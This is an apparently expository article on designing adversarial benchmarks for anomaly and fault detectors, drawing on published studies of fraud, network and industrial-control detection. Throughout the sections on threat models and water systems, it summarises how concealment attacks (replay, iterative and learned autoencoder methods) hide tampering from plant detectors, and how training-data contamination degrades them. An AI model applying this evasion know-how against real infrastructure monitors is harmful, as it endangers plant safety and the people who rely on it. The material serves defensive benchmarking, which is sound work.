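# Building a reproducible adversarial benchmark for anomaly and fault detectors

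## What an adversarial benchmark of a detector measures

An anomaly detector is a model that picks out unusual inputs, such as a payment made with a stolen card, readings from a sticking valve, or an image of a scratched metal part. An ordinary test of such a model uses faults and frauds as they occurred. An adversarial benchmark adds an opponent who alters the inputs within stated limits to mislead the detector, and measures how well the detector still works. Researchers have built such benchmarks for chemical plants, networks, payment data, time series and inspection images. Their scores are hard to compare, because one detector may score higher than another either because it is more robust or because it was attacked with less effort.

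### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Anomalies are rare and varied, and labelled examples are scarce, so most detectors learn mainly from normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual formal account. Normal behaviour follows a probability distribution with density p⁺(x), and an anomaly is any input where that density is at or below a small threshold. Since p⁺ is usually unknown, the detector estimates it from data, or estimates something that ranks inputs in the same order, and turns the estimate into an anomaly score A(x). A common score is the negative logarithm of the estimated density, which is high for improbable inputs. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest normal examples, or a network's error in reconstructing the input.

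A detector needs a threshold to turn scores into decisions. A common way to set one is to score a batch of normal data and choose the value that, say, 1% of the batch exceeds. Any input that scores above the threshold raises an alarm, so the detector can miss an anomaly that scores too low or raise a false alarm on a normal input that scores too high. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and the right balance depends on the application. Ruff and colleagues say that misses are the more serious error in fraud detection and medical diagnosis, while false alarms are the greater burden in monitoring large data streams.

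"Detection" also covers several tasks, and benchmarks mix them. In unsupervised anomaly detection, the task just described, the training set contains only normal inputs, or unlabelled inputs that are nearly all normal. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) trains an image detector in this setting, with real defects appearing only in the test.

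In supervised fault diagnosis, by contrast, the training data include a label for each type of fault, and the model must identify the fault as well as detect it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a standard simulation of a chemical plant. It gives the model a window of readings from 52 sensors and measures accuracy over the normal state and 28 fault types. It defines an attack as successful when the predicted class changes, so changing the prediction from fault 3 to fault 7 counts even though the model still reports a fault.

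Supervised intrusion and fraud detection usually involves two classes, with labelled examples of both. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tests detectors on four public financial datasets, in which the share of positive cases ranges from 0.17% for card fraud to 20% for loan default. Papers on intrusion detection can be confusing because they use "attack" for both the intrusion and the alteration that hides it.

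Ruff and colleagues regard the fully labelled case as classification rather than anomaly detection in the strict sense if the labelled anomalies represent all future ones, which they think is rarely true. Unlike an unsupervised detector, a fraud classifier has trained on the kind of record that the attacker starts from. The robust accuracy of a 28-fault classifier and the robust AUROC of an image detector are therefore not directly comparable.

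### Evasion and the size of a change

Evasion means changing an input at test time so that the detector scores an anomaly as normal. The attacker does not alter the training data or the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture and training data, and can compute gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input feature. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the output, which may be a numerical score or only whether the detector raises an alarm. Grey-box attackers fall in between.

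An attacker without access to a model's internals can also craft inputs against a substitute model and hope they work on the target. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) uses this method on network intrusion detectors, generating altered traffic against one feed-forward neural network and then trying it on other models.

The attacker also needs a limit, or the test is trivial, since anyone can evade a fraud detector by replacing the fraud with an honest payment. Write δ for the change, the altered input minus the original. Benchmarks measure its size with one of three norms:

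- L∞ is the largest absolute change to any single feature.
- L2 is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares.
- L0 is the number of features that change at all.

For δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0), L∞ is 0.4, L2 is 0.5 and L0 is 2. The number ε (epsilon) is the largest value the chosen norm may take. The choice of norm is an assumption about the attacker. An L∞ bound lets the attacker change every feature slightly, while an L0 bound allows arbitrary changes to a few features, which is closer to what someone who has taken over two sensors could do.

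A value of ε is hard to interpret without units. Zeng and colleagues use an L∞ bound of 0.1 on features after preprocessing, which is a tenth of a standard deviation for a numerical field such as an amount. On an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 brightness steps.

### From one gradient step to many

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

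x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, which training minimizes, θ is the model's parameters, and y is the correct label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such a crude method works. If the model's n weights have average size m, the sign step moves the output by εmn. With ε and m both at 0.1, two features shift the output by 0.02, while 520 features (52 sensors over ten time steps) shift it by 5.2, even though no single reading moves by more than 0.1. For a linear model, the sign step is also the most damaging step possible within the L∞ bound. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25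 on pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

On a curved model the step is only a first guess. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers wanted speed rather than the best possible attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, spends more computation. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

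xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where L is again the loss and α is a step size, usually smaller than ε. The attack starts at the original input or at a random point within ε of it. It computes the gradient there, moves each feature by α, and then applies the projection Π, which returns the point to the allowed region. Under an L∞ bound the projection simply clips each feature to within ε of its original value. Then the attack computes a fresh gradient at the new point and repeats.

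A detector trained on normal data has no class loss to increase, so Mirzaei and colleagues use the anomaly score A(x) instead. Their attack lowers the score when the input is an anomaly and raises it when the input is normal. In the update, A replaces L, and the plus sign becomes a minus for an anomaly.

A made-up detector with two features shows the difference between the two attacks. Its inputs are a temperature x₁ and a pressure x₂, both standardised so that normal operation is near zero. Its score is A(x) = x₁² + 4x₂², and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds 2.5. A fault produces the reading (2.0, 0.1). The attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.5, and PGD uses steps of α = 0.2.

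| Stage | Signs of the gradient | New reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fault | | (2.0, 0.1) | 4.04 |
| FGSM, single step | (+, +) | (1.5, −0.4) | 2.89 |
| PGD, step 1 | (+, +) | (1.8, −0.1) | 3.28 |
| PGD, step 2 | (+, −) | (1.6, 0.1) | 2.60 |
| PGD, step 3 | (+, +) | (1.4, −0.1), clipped to (1.5, −0.1) | 2.29 |

FGSM moves the pressure so far past its normal value that the detector still raises an alarm. At PGD's second step, the gradient's sign for pressure has flipped, so PGD reverses direction and brings the anomaly score below the threshold. With the same detector and ε, a benchmark that ran only FGSM would record a detection, and one that ran PGD would record an evasion. A failed attack doesn't show that the detector is robust, because a better attack might succeed. The score under attack is therefore an upper bound on robustness.

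Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from neural networks on small images, but many fraud detectors are gradient-boosted trees, which give the attacker no gradient to follow. For this reason, Zeng and colleagues do not treat their PGD-style results on the tree model XGBoost as evidence of robustness, and test it with black-box attacks instead.

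### The basic scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly higher than a random normal input. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scoring, whatever the share of anomalies in the data.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real anomalies) against recall (the share of anomalies that raise an alarm) as the alarm threshold changes. Its chance level equals the share of anomalies in the test set, so readers need that share to interpret a PR-AUC score.

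To measure detection at a fixed false-positive rate, the benchmark sets the detector's threshold to give the rate of false alarms an operator will accept, for instance 0.1% of normal inputs. The score is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm at that threshold.

A detector can have a high AUROC even when most of its alarms are false. The card-fraud data in *FraudBench* hold 284,807 transactions, of which 0.17%, or about 480, are fraudulent. Suppose the lowest-scoring fraud outscores exactly 99% of the legitimate transactions. AUROC is then at least 0.99, but a threshold low enough to catch every fraud also flags about 2,800 legitimate transactions, so only about one alarm in seven is real.

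Examples like this have led many researchers to prefer PR-AUC whenever anomalies are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that as a general rule. They prove that AUROC weighs all false positives equally while PR-AUC gives more weight to those at high scores, so the choice should depend on which mistakes do the most harm. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, objects that areas under these curves average over thresholds no operator would select, and evaluates 11 plant detectors at a false-positive rate declared beforehand. Performance at a declared rate seems the better main score for a benchmark with a known operator.

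A robust score is any of these measures computed on attacked inputs. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), PGD lowers the AUROC of undefended image detectors from above 75% to between about 21% and 34%. These values are below the 50% expected from guessing because the attack pushes defective parts down the ranking and sound parts up. An attacker who could alter only the images of defective parts would lower the AUROC less with the same ε, so the same detector would appear more robust.

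### What a benchmark has to fix

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. NIST traces the earliest known cases to 1988, followed by work on spam filters in 2004, and dates gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013. Standardised testing came out of image classification, where stronger attacks kept breaking published defences. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, set common attacks and values of ε for a public leaderboard. Builders of detector benchmarks adopted the attacks and much of the procedure, but these don't fit detectors perfectly. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a slightly altered loan record may break the arithmetic that links its instalments to its principal. A detector's errors also depend on a threshold that somebody chose, whereas a classifier's prediction is either right or wrong. Even without attacks, how to compare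 detectors is less settled. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows that a very basic method can look convincing under the common practice of averaging AUROC ranks over many datasets.

A detector benchmark therefore has to state more than an attack and an ε.

| Component | What it fixes | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What the attacker wants, knows and can change | Whether the score concerns an insider or a stranger |
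| Data | The records, their split, the share and kinds of anomaly | Whether easy anomalies carry the average |
| Attack budget | ε with its norm and units; steps and queries | Whether the detector resisted or the attacker hardly moved |
| Validity rules | Which altered inputs could exist | Whether the evasions could ever reach the detector |
| Attacks | Algorithms, settings, restarts | Whether a high score reflects a weak attack |
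| Scores | The measure, the threshold rule, which inputs the attack alters | Whether two numbers measure the same thing |
| Comparison rules | Equal data, tuning and number of runs | Whether the winner simply had more tries |
| Released files | Code, splits, models, attacked inputs | Whether anyone can check the other entries |

The largest difference comes from how an attack handles validity rules. On a set of loan records, Zeng and colleagues ran a white-box attack that ignored the rules of the domain, then discarded every impossible record, which left an average of 3.7 successful evasions. With the same ε, an attack that obeyed the rules from the start and changed only the fields a borrower controls produced an average of 2,832.3. The smaller figure alone would make the detector look almost impossible to evade.

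The make-up of the data can also change a result in ways that are easy to miss. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial changes cut the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, by up to 78% for reconnaissance traffic and by 0.04% for another category of intrusion. An average over the two depends mostly on how much of each the test set contains. Blakely used the same method to construct disturbances for a simulated chemical process and a real sodium facility. Detectors that ranked high on one tended to rank high on the other, but detection rates on one did not predict those on the other. Simulator results may therefore support a claim about which detector is better without reliably predicting how many disturbances it will catch in a plant.

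Comparison rules, such as how many runs count, can change a benchmark's results. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026) applied 12 measures used for time-series detectors to the output of generators with no skill. With one run per generator, the newer measures did not reward this output. When only the best of several runs counted, the generators scored as well as the leading detectors on every measure based on the ROC curve and on affiliation-F1, a variant of the F1 score made for time series. They did not reach that level on measures based on the precision-recall curve. The test code is public and uses each measure's original implementation, fixed at one version, so readers can rerun the test.

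## Deciding what the attacker wants, knows and can reach

The builder of a benchmark has to write its threat model before choosing any attack, because the choices in it can reverse a result. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) studied a detector that monitors 43 sensors in a simulated water network. When someone tampered with the pumps and valves, the detector raised an alarm in 60% of the affected time steps. Replaying old readings on 25 of the sensors to hide the tampering raised that figure to 94%, while replaying them on all 43 lowered it to zero.

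### Hiding anomalies, causing false alarms, or both

A saboteur wants the detector to raise no alarm, while someone trying to make operators distrust the detector or switch it off wants it to raise false alarms. Published tests differ in which of these goals they simulate. Erba and colleagues use a one-sided goal, altering only readings from periods of tampering and measuring recall over those time steps. Mirzaei and colleagues use a two-sided goal, as does *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024), whose attack lowers the anomaly scores of defective images and raises those of sound ones.

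A two-sided attack requires the attacker to control every input. Someone who has tampered with an inspection camera might have that control, but a card thief can't alter other customers' payments, so a two-sided test of a fraud detector models an unlikely attacker.

Reporting the two directions separately avoids the problem. A bound proved by Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* helps explain why the two results can differ. It applies to their anomaly detector for tabular data. If the detector's network is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, then an input change of L2 size ε moves the anomaly score by at most (L + 1)ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the score moves by at most 0.2, so if the threshold is 2.5, no such attack can hide an anomaly that scores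 above 2.7 or cause a false alarm on a normal input that scores below 2.3. There may be many anomalies just above the threshold and few normal inputs just below it, or the reverse, so a detector may resist one kind of attack and not the other.

Some attackers want to fool another system and only need the detector to stay silent. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who wants to mislead a second model, which uses the same data to judge the condition of a hydraulic rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The attack succeeds if this model reports a part as healthier than it is and the detector raises no alarm. The detector flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But in 64.7% of all pairings of a prediction task with a small set of compromised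 channels, some change to those channels would shift the prediction while leaving the detector's output the same, to a first approximation.

They then compared attacks of equal size. Attacks that followed only the second model's gradient caused the most wrong predictions, but set off the alarm at least 94.8% of the time. An attack designed only to avoid the detector caused falsely reassuring errors in 5.1–7.3% of cases, depending on the data split, while one designed both to avoid the detector and to cause wrong predictions did so in 11.9–16.9%. A benchmark that counts only missed alarms would not capture this difference in harm.

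### What the attacker knows

The attacker may know the model, its threshold, its training data or its outputs, or may have only recordings of normal operation. The labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" do not separate these cases clearly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that researchers use them for slightly different sets of assumptions. Erba and colleagues address this by describing the attacker's access to plant data and knowledge of the detector separately.

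The target is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal sensor readings. Its anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the readings and the network's reconstruction of them, and the threshold is the 99.5th percentile of that error on the training data. Readings travel from programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run each part of the plant, to a central supervisory system that feeds the detector. The attacker intercepts the readings on the way.

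The iterative attack assumes a white-box attacker who knows the model and its threshold and can look up each sensor's reconstruction error, but it needs no gradients. The attack finds the sensor with the largest error, tries values from that sensor's normal range, and keeps whichever value lowers the average error most. Then it moves to the sensor that now has the largest error, and continues until the score falls below the threshold or the attack runs out of attempts.

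The learned attack is designed for a black-box attacker who knows only that the detector works by reconstruction. This attacker can't send test queries, because a failed one could set off the alarm, and so has less access than NIST's black-box attacker. The attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it. During the tampering, this autoencoder turns the abnormal readings into ones that resemble normal operation. A final step rounds on/off signals to permitted values and sets a stopped pump's speed to zero.

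When the attacker controlled every sensor, both attacks cut recall on BATADAL, the simulated network, from 0.60 to 0.14. On WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore, recall fell from 0.68 to 0.07 under the iterative attack and to 0.31 under the learned one. The learned attack needed few recordings on BATADAL, where a quarter of the normal data was enough to cut recall to 0.16.

Knowing the process is different from knowing the detector, and Blakely defines attackers by how well they know the process. At the mildest level, the attacker knows each reading's normal range. At the next level, the attacker also knows the plant's physics and how its readings move together. The altered values stay inside the permitted range at both levels, so a simple limit alarm would not detect them. Blakely treats the link between knowledge and severity as a modelling assumption, and notes that an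 attacker who queried the detector would be stronger than any in the test. High detection rates in such a benchmark therefore show that a detector catches plausible disturbances, but are only weak evidence that it would catch an attacker who has studied it.

### Which sensors, and how fast

Few intruders control a whole plant, so Erba and colleagues also tested attackers who could alter only some of the sensors. Most of these tests favoured the attacker by using the sensors that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often. In one test, the attacker instead controlled whichever sensors reported to a single PLC. The table shows the detector's recall, so lower figures mean better concealment.

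| Sensors the attacker can alter | Replay | Iterative | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BATADAL** (recall without concealment 0.60) | | | |
| All 43 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Those on one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **WADI** (recall without concealment 0.68) | | | |
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
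| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replay works at least as well as any other method for an attacker who controls everything, though it requires no knowledge of the detector and no computation. With partial control, it often makes the attack easier to detect, because the detector has learned how tank level and pump flow relate, and yesterday's tank level does not match today's pump flow.

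Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. Their results support this better for BATADAL than for WADI, where replaying 70 of the 82 sensors still lowered recall to 0.55, and replaying four lowered it to 0.44. The comparison also puts replay at some disadvantage, because the partial replays used sensors that suited the iterative attack. On BATADAL, replaying the sensors of one PLC worked nearly as well as the other attacks, perhaps because those sensors measure the same part of the network and their old readings are consistent with one another. A threat model should therefore list the sensors the attacker controls, as well as their number. The attack code represents this list as the mutability mask.

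The benchmark should also list what the attacker can read. Under the learned attack, the detector's recall on BATADAL was 0.39 when the attacker could read only the PLC whose sensors they altered, and 0.34 when they could read the whole network. On WADI, recall was 0.45 and 0.36 respectively.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on industrial intrusion detectors that changes when reports arrive but not what they contain. A benchmark that lets the attacker alter only values can't represent this attack. It also matters whether the attacker can change raw signals or the summaries computed from them. Chebolu and colleagues let the attacker rescale or shift a compromised channel's raw signal, and then they recompute the averages and other summaries that the detector uses. An attacker who could edit those summaries directly would have more power than control of a sensor provides.

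Blakely makes the threat model reusable across plants by having the disturbances refer to instruments by function. For example, a disturbance that makes a flow oscillate specifies a flow to alter, a pressure that should respond and a pump signal that should not. A separate file matches these roles to each plant's instruments. Two of the nine disturbances can't run on the simulator because it lacks the necessary equipment, and the benchmark records them as absent there.

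Finally, an attack on a running plant has to alter each reading before the next one arrives. The learned attack took about 2 milliseconds per time step on BATADAL and 5 on WADI. The iterative attack averaged 2.28 seconds on BATADAL, which is fast enough because readings arrive every 15 minutes. On WADI, where they arrive every second, it averaged 0.60 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.41, so some steps probably took more than a second. Erba and colleagues also ran both attacks live on the WADI testbed, with readings every ten seconds and all the sensors under their control. The detector caught four of five kinds of tampering when they were not concealed, and none when either attack was used to conceal them. A benchmark that runs on stored files should still enforce the time limit and hide future readings from the attacker.

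### Altering test inputs or training data

All these attacks leave the trained detector as it is. An attacker who can reach the plant's archives may instead contaminate the data from which the detector learns what is normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors this way on data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed. The detectors trained only on supposedly normal records, and the contamination took three forms:

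- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records to the training set as if they were normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise leaves the number of records unchanged and adds small random errors to some of them.

Ozbek and colleagues added or altered records equal in number to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They retrained every detector for each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They set each threshold on clean labelled data and tested on clean data, so any loss came from the training set. The table lists eight of the detectors with their largest fall in F1 across the 12 conditions. The last column is the clean score minus that fall.

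| Detector | Basis of its anomaly score | Clean F1 | Largest loss | F1 after loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing a sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| LOF | Density relative to 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| ABOD | Angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| KNN | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
| One-class SVM | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
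| PCA | Error after linear compression | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| HBOS | A histogram for each feature | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Isolation forest | Random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |

The detectors' ranking under clean training nearly reverses. Random injection at 1% cut KNN from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder from 0.881 to about 0.440. KNN probably drops because, once five similar attack records are in the training set, a new attack of the same kind has five close neighbours and gets a low anomaly score. PCA and HBOS summarise the whole training set, so a few bad records affect them less. Isolation forest lost no performance, but it missed 42% of attack records even with clean training.

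The data split may exaggerate some of the losses. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided individual records at random, so an injected record can come from moments before or after a test record in the same incident. This would most affect detectors that rely on close neighbours. For the LSTM autoencoder, the test set is the second half of the attack period, but the injected records come from a random sample of the whole period, so they may include some of the test records.

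Feature noise did little damage, but its standard deviation was only 15% of each feature's. None of the three methods optimised the contamination against a particular detector, so an attacker who did might harm PCA or the SVM more than these small losses indicate.

Contamination should have its own track and ranking in a benchmark, because an average of contamination and evasion results would describe neither attacker. The contamination budget is a share of the training records, which cannot be converted into an ε on test inputs. The attacker needs access to archives or labels, while an evasion attacker needs access to live readings. Contamination also tests a training procedure, so each condition requires a new model, whereas an evasion test can attack one trained model many times. Contamination can happen without an attacker, when someone mislabels an incident or merges the wrong log files,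 so even an operator who considers evasion far-fetched has a reason to run this track.

### Is a white-box attacker realistic?

Many robustness tests assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model. One reason is that a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, since an attacker who has gradients is free to ignore them, as *Cutting through Buggy Adversarial Example Defenses* (2024) points out. Another is that defences which fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too, as *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reports. *Obfuscated Gradients* lets a defender keep some things secret, but holds that a convincing threat model must at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to make queries.

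Researchers who work on network intrusion detection often disagree about what an attacker can know. In *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) argue that only a system's administrators know its details, and that repeated queries are likely to give the attacker away. They also doubt that outsiders can usually obtain the training data or build a good substitute model. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 industrial practitioners and found that every threat model they examined applied somewhere in practice, but that research often gave attackers information they would seldom have.

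*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) examines a proposed attack on a healthcare model and concludes that the attack would require help from technical staff, who could simply bypass the model. Similarly, an intruder who can rewrite every reading in a water network may have enough control of the supervisory system to silence the alarm directly. An intruder who controls only one PLC makes a better test because they still have to get past the detector.

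The objection to gradients is weaker in the plant studies, where attackers did well without them. On BATADAL, the learned attack matched the white-box attack using only recordings. Chebolu and colleagues compared white-box attacks with attacks built on substitute models. The median harm was 0.155 with full knowledge, between 0.058 and 0.156 with substitutes of the same architecture, and 0.089 with a different architecture. Secrecy helped in some of these cases, but a defender could not rely on it. It helped more on WADI, where recall was 0.31 against the learned attack and 0.07 against the white-box attack, so a white-box test alone would have overstated what an outsider could do.

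It seems best to compare detectors by their white-box results and to report black-box results beside them as an estimate for a particular site. *Baiting AI* (2026), a study of attacks on industrial systems, gives the black-box case priority and adds grey-box and white-box tests. Either way, the white-box result should be the detector's lowest score under any permitted attack, including attacks that use no knowledge of the model. On BATADAL with every sensor under attack, the white-box method left recall at 0.14, but plain replay left it at zero, which is therefore the worst case for that detector.

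### A threat model for one plant

The form below applies these choices to WADI, using details from Erba and colleagues. It describes an intruder who has taken over one PLC and wants to hide physical tampering. Its two knowledge tracks show how much protection comes from keeping the detector secret.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plant and data | WADI water-distribution testbed; 82 sensors, one reading per second |
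| Goal | Hide tampering with the physical process; causing false alarms is not a goal |
| Inputs the attack alters | Only readings from periods of tampering |
| Measure of success | Recall over those time steps, at the threshold set before the attack |
| Knowledge of the process | Up to 14 days of recorded normal operation |
| Knowledge of the detector, track A | The full model, its threshold and the error for each sensor |
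| Knowledge of the detector, track B | Only that it works by reconstruction |
| Queries | Track A: unlimited, on a private copy. Track B: none |
| Can read | All traffic to the supervisory system |
| Can alter | Values from the sensors on one PLC, listed by name |
| Cannot alter | Other sensors, the timing of reports, the model, the threshold, the training data |
| Time limit | One second per reading, with no access to future readings |
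| Stage | Test inputs only; contaminated training data has a separate track |
| Published reference points | Recall 0.68 without concealment; 0.12 for the iterative attack (track A); 0.36 for the learned attack (track B) |

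## Choosing and cleaning datasets from several domains

Many datasets that work well enough for an ordinary test of detectors fail in an adversarial one. A suitable dataset has to meet six conditions:

- The labels are correct. An evasion attack starts from inputs labelled as anomalies. If some of them are really normal, the detector passes them without any attack, and the benchmark counts them as evasions.
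- The test set holds enough separate anomalies to tell two detectors apart.
- The features have a known meaning and known units. Otherwise nobody can say whether an altered input could exist, or how large a change of 0.1 is.
- The licence permits release of the altered inputs, so that others can check the result.
- Nothing from the test set leaks into training. Leakage can raise scores under attack as well as clean ones. If the training data include a copy of a test anomaly, the altered anomaly still lies within ε of an example the detector may have memorised.
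- Clean performance leaves room to measure a loss. A detector that finds 5% of anomalies before the attack can lose at most five points.

Most of the public datasets below fail at least one of these conditions. Some of the failures are repairable.

### The simulated chemical plant

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulation of a fictitious chemical plant with a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper. The original data take up 58 MB. Pozdnyakov and colleagues use an extended 5.2 GB version with 2,800 runs, 100 for each of 28 fault types. Each run has 52 variables and 2,000 time steps, for a total of 5.6 million time steps. The complete release, *Extended Tennessee Eastman Reference Data*, is larger and covers six operating modes. Each run represents 100 hours of operation, with a reading every three minutes. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes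 on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (2023) reports that it contains 84,000 single-fault runs.

These data meet most of the conditions. The simulator introduces each fault at a known moment, so the labels are correct by construction. The variables have names and units, such as a stripper level in percent. Pozdnyakov and colleagues measured accuracies between 0.89 and 0.91 for three neural networks on clean data, high enough that an attack could lower them substantially.

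Detectors usually read the data through a sliding window, so splitting it into training and test sets needs care. With the 32-step window that Pozdnyakov and colleagues use, two neighbouring windows share 31 of their 32 readings, and assigning windows at random puts near-copies in both sets. Assigning whole runs avoids this, and 100 runs per fault are enough to do so.

Every fault starts at step 601, which is a less obvious defect. A detector that sees the elapsed time, or a whole run at once, can learn when faults start instead of how to recognize them. This timing also makes 1,400 of the 2,000 steps in each run faulty, so anomalies make up 70% of the data unless the builder adds fault-free runs. A benchmark for rare faults should include fault-free runs and start its test sequences at random points.

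Some of the faults are very hard to detect. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows a common rule for the original data and leaves out faults 3, 9 and 15, because they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the readings. Leaving them out raises a detector's average accuracy, so that average can't be compared with one from a paper that keeps them. Keeping them adds misses that the attack didn't cause. The benchmark's builder can keep these faults and report their results separately.

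The remaining doubt is whether the Tennessee Eastman data are realistic. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes them as still essentially deterministic, despite some added noise, and significantly different from real plant data. The February 2026 supporting information for *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (2026) introduced a benchmark on a pilot-scale distillation plant for the same reason. This lack of realism is probably a bigger problem for an adversarial benchmark than an ordinary one, because a small alteration stands out more among unusually regular readings than among the noise of a real plant.

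### Water systems

SWaT and WADI, the water testbeds from the previous section, belong to iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* lists 11 days of data from 51 sensors and actuators, with attacks on the last four days. *Water Distribution (WaDi)* lists 16 days of data from 123 sensors and actuators, with 15 attacks over two days.

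These datasets have a reading every second but contain very few separate anomalous events. SWaT's attack period contains 449,920 time steps, of which 12.14% are anomalous according to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), or about 54,600 steps. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) grouped consecutive attack labels and found 35 separate segments in SWaT and 14 in WADI.

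One of the 35 anomalous events in SWaT lasts about ten hours. Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *TimeSeAD*, put its length at nearly 36,000 time steps, and *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) calculates that it accounts for around 65% of all anomalous steps. A detector that caught only this event would therefore have a recall of about 0.65 over time steps, and an attacker who hid only this event could cut a perfect detector's recall to about 0.35. A benchmark on SWaT should report how many of the 35 events each detector finds, and treat 35 as its sample size.

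Wagner and colleagues go further and judge SWaT and WADI unsuitable for evaluating detectors of this kind. In both datasets, the readings change drastically in the second half of the test period, and some effects of an attack appear in a sensor only after the label has returned to normal. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* reports that the baselines of SWaT's chemical analysers shift by 18 standard deviations between recordings, and excludes those channels from training. A detector that uses those channels may raise alarms because of drift. Any that fall during an attack count as detections, and concealing the attack on other sensors will not remove them, so the detector appears robust when it is only responding to drift.

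BATADAL, the simulated network, comes from a 2017 competition and has different problems. WaterFutures' *BATADAL (BATtle of the Attack Detection ALgorithms)* lists one year of normal operation, about six months with partly labelled attacks, and a three-month test file issued without labels. iTrust's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)* adds that some labels in the six-month file are only approximate. WaterFutures also warns that an attacker may already have manipulated the recorded readings. A "clean" score on BATADAL can therefore be based partly on readings altered to hide an attack, even before the benchmark applies its own.

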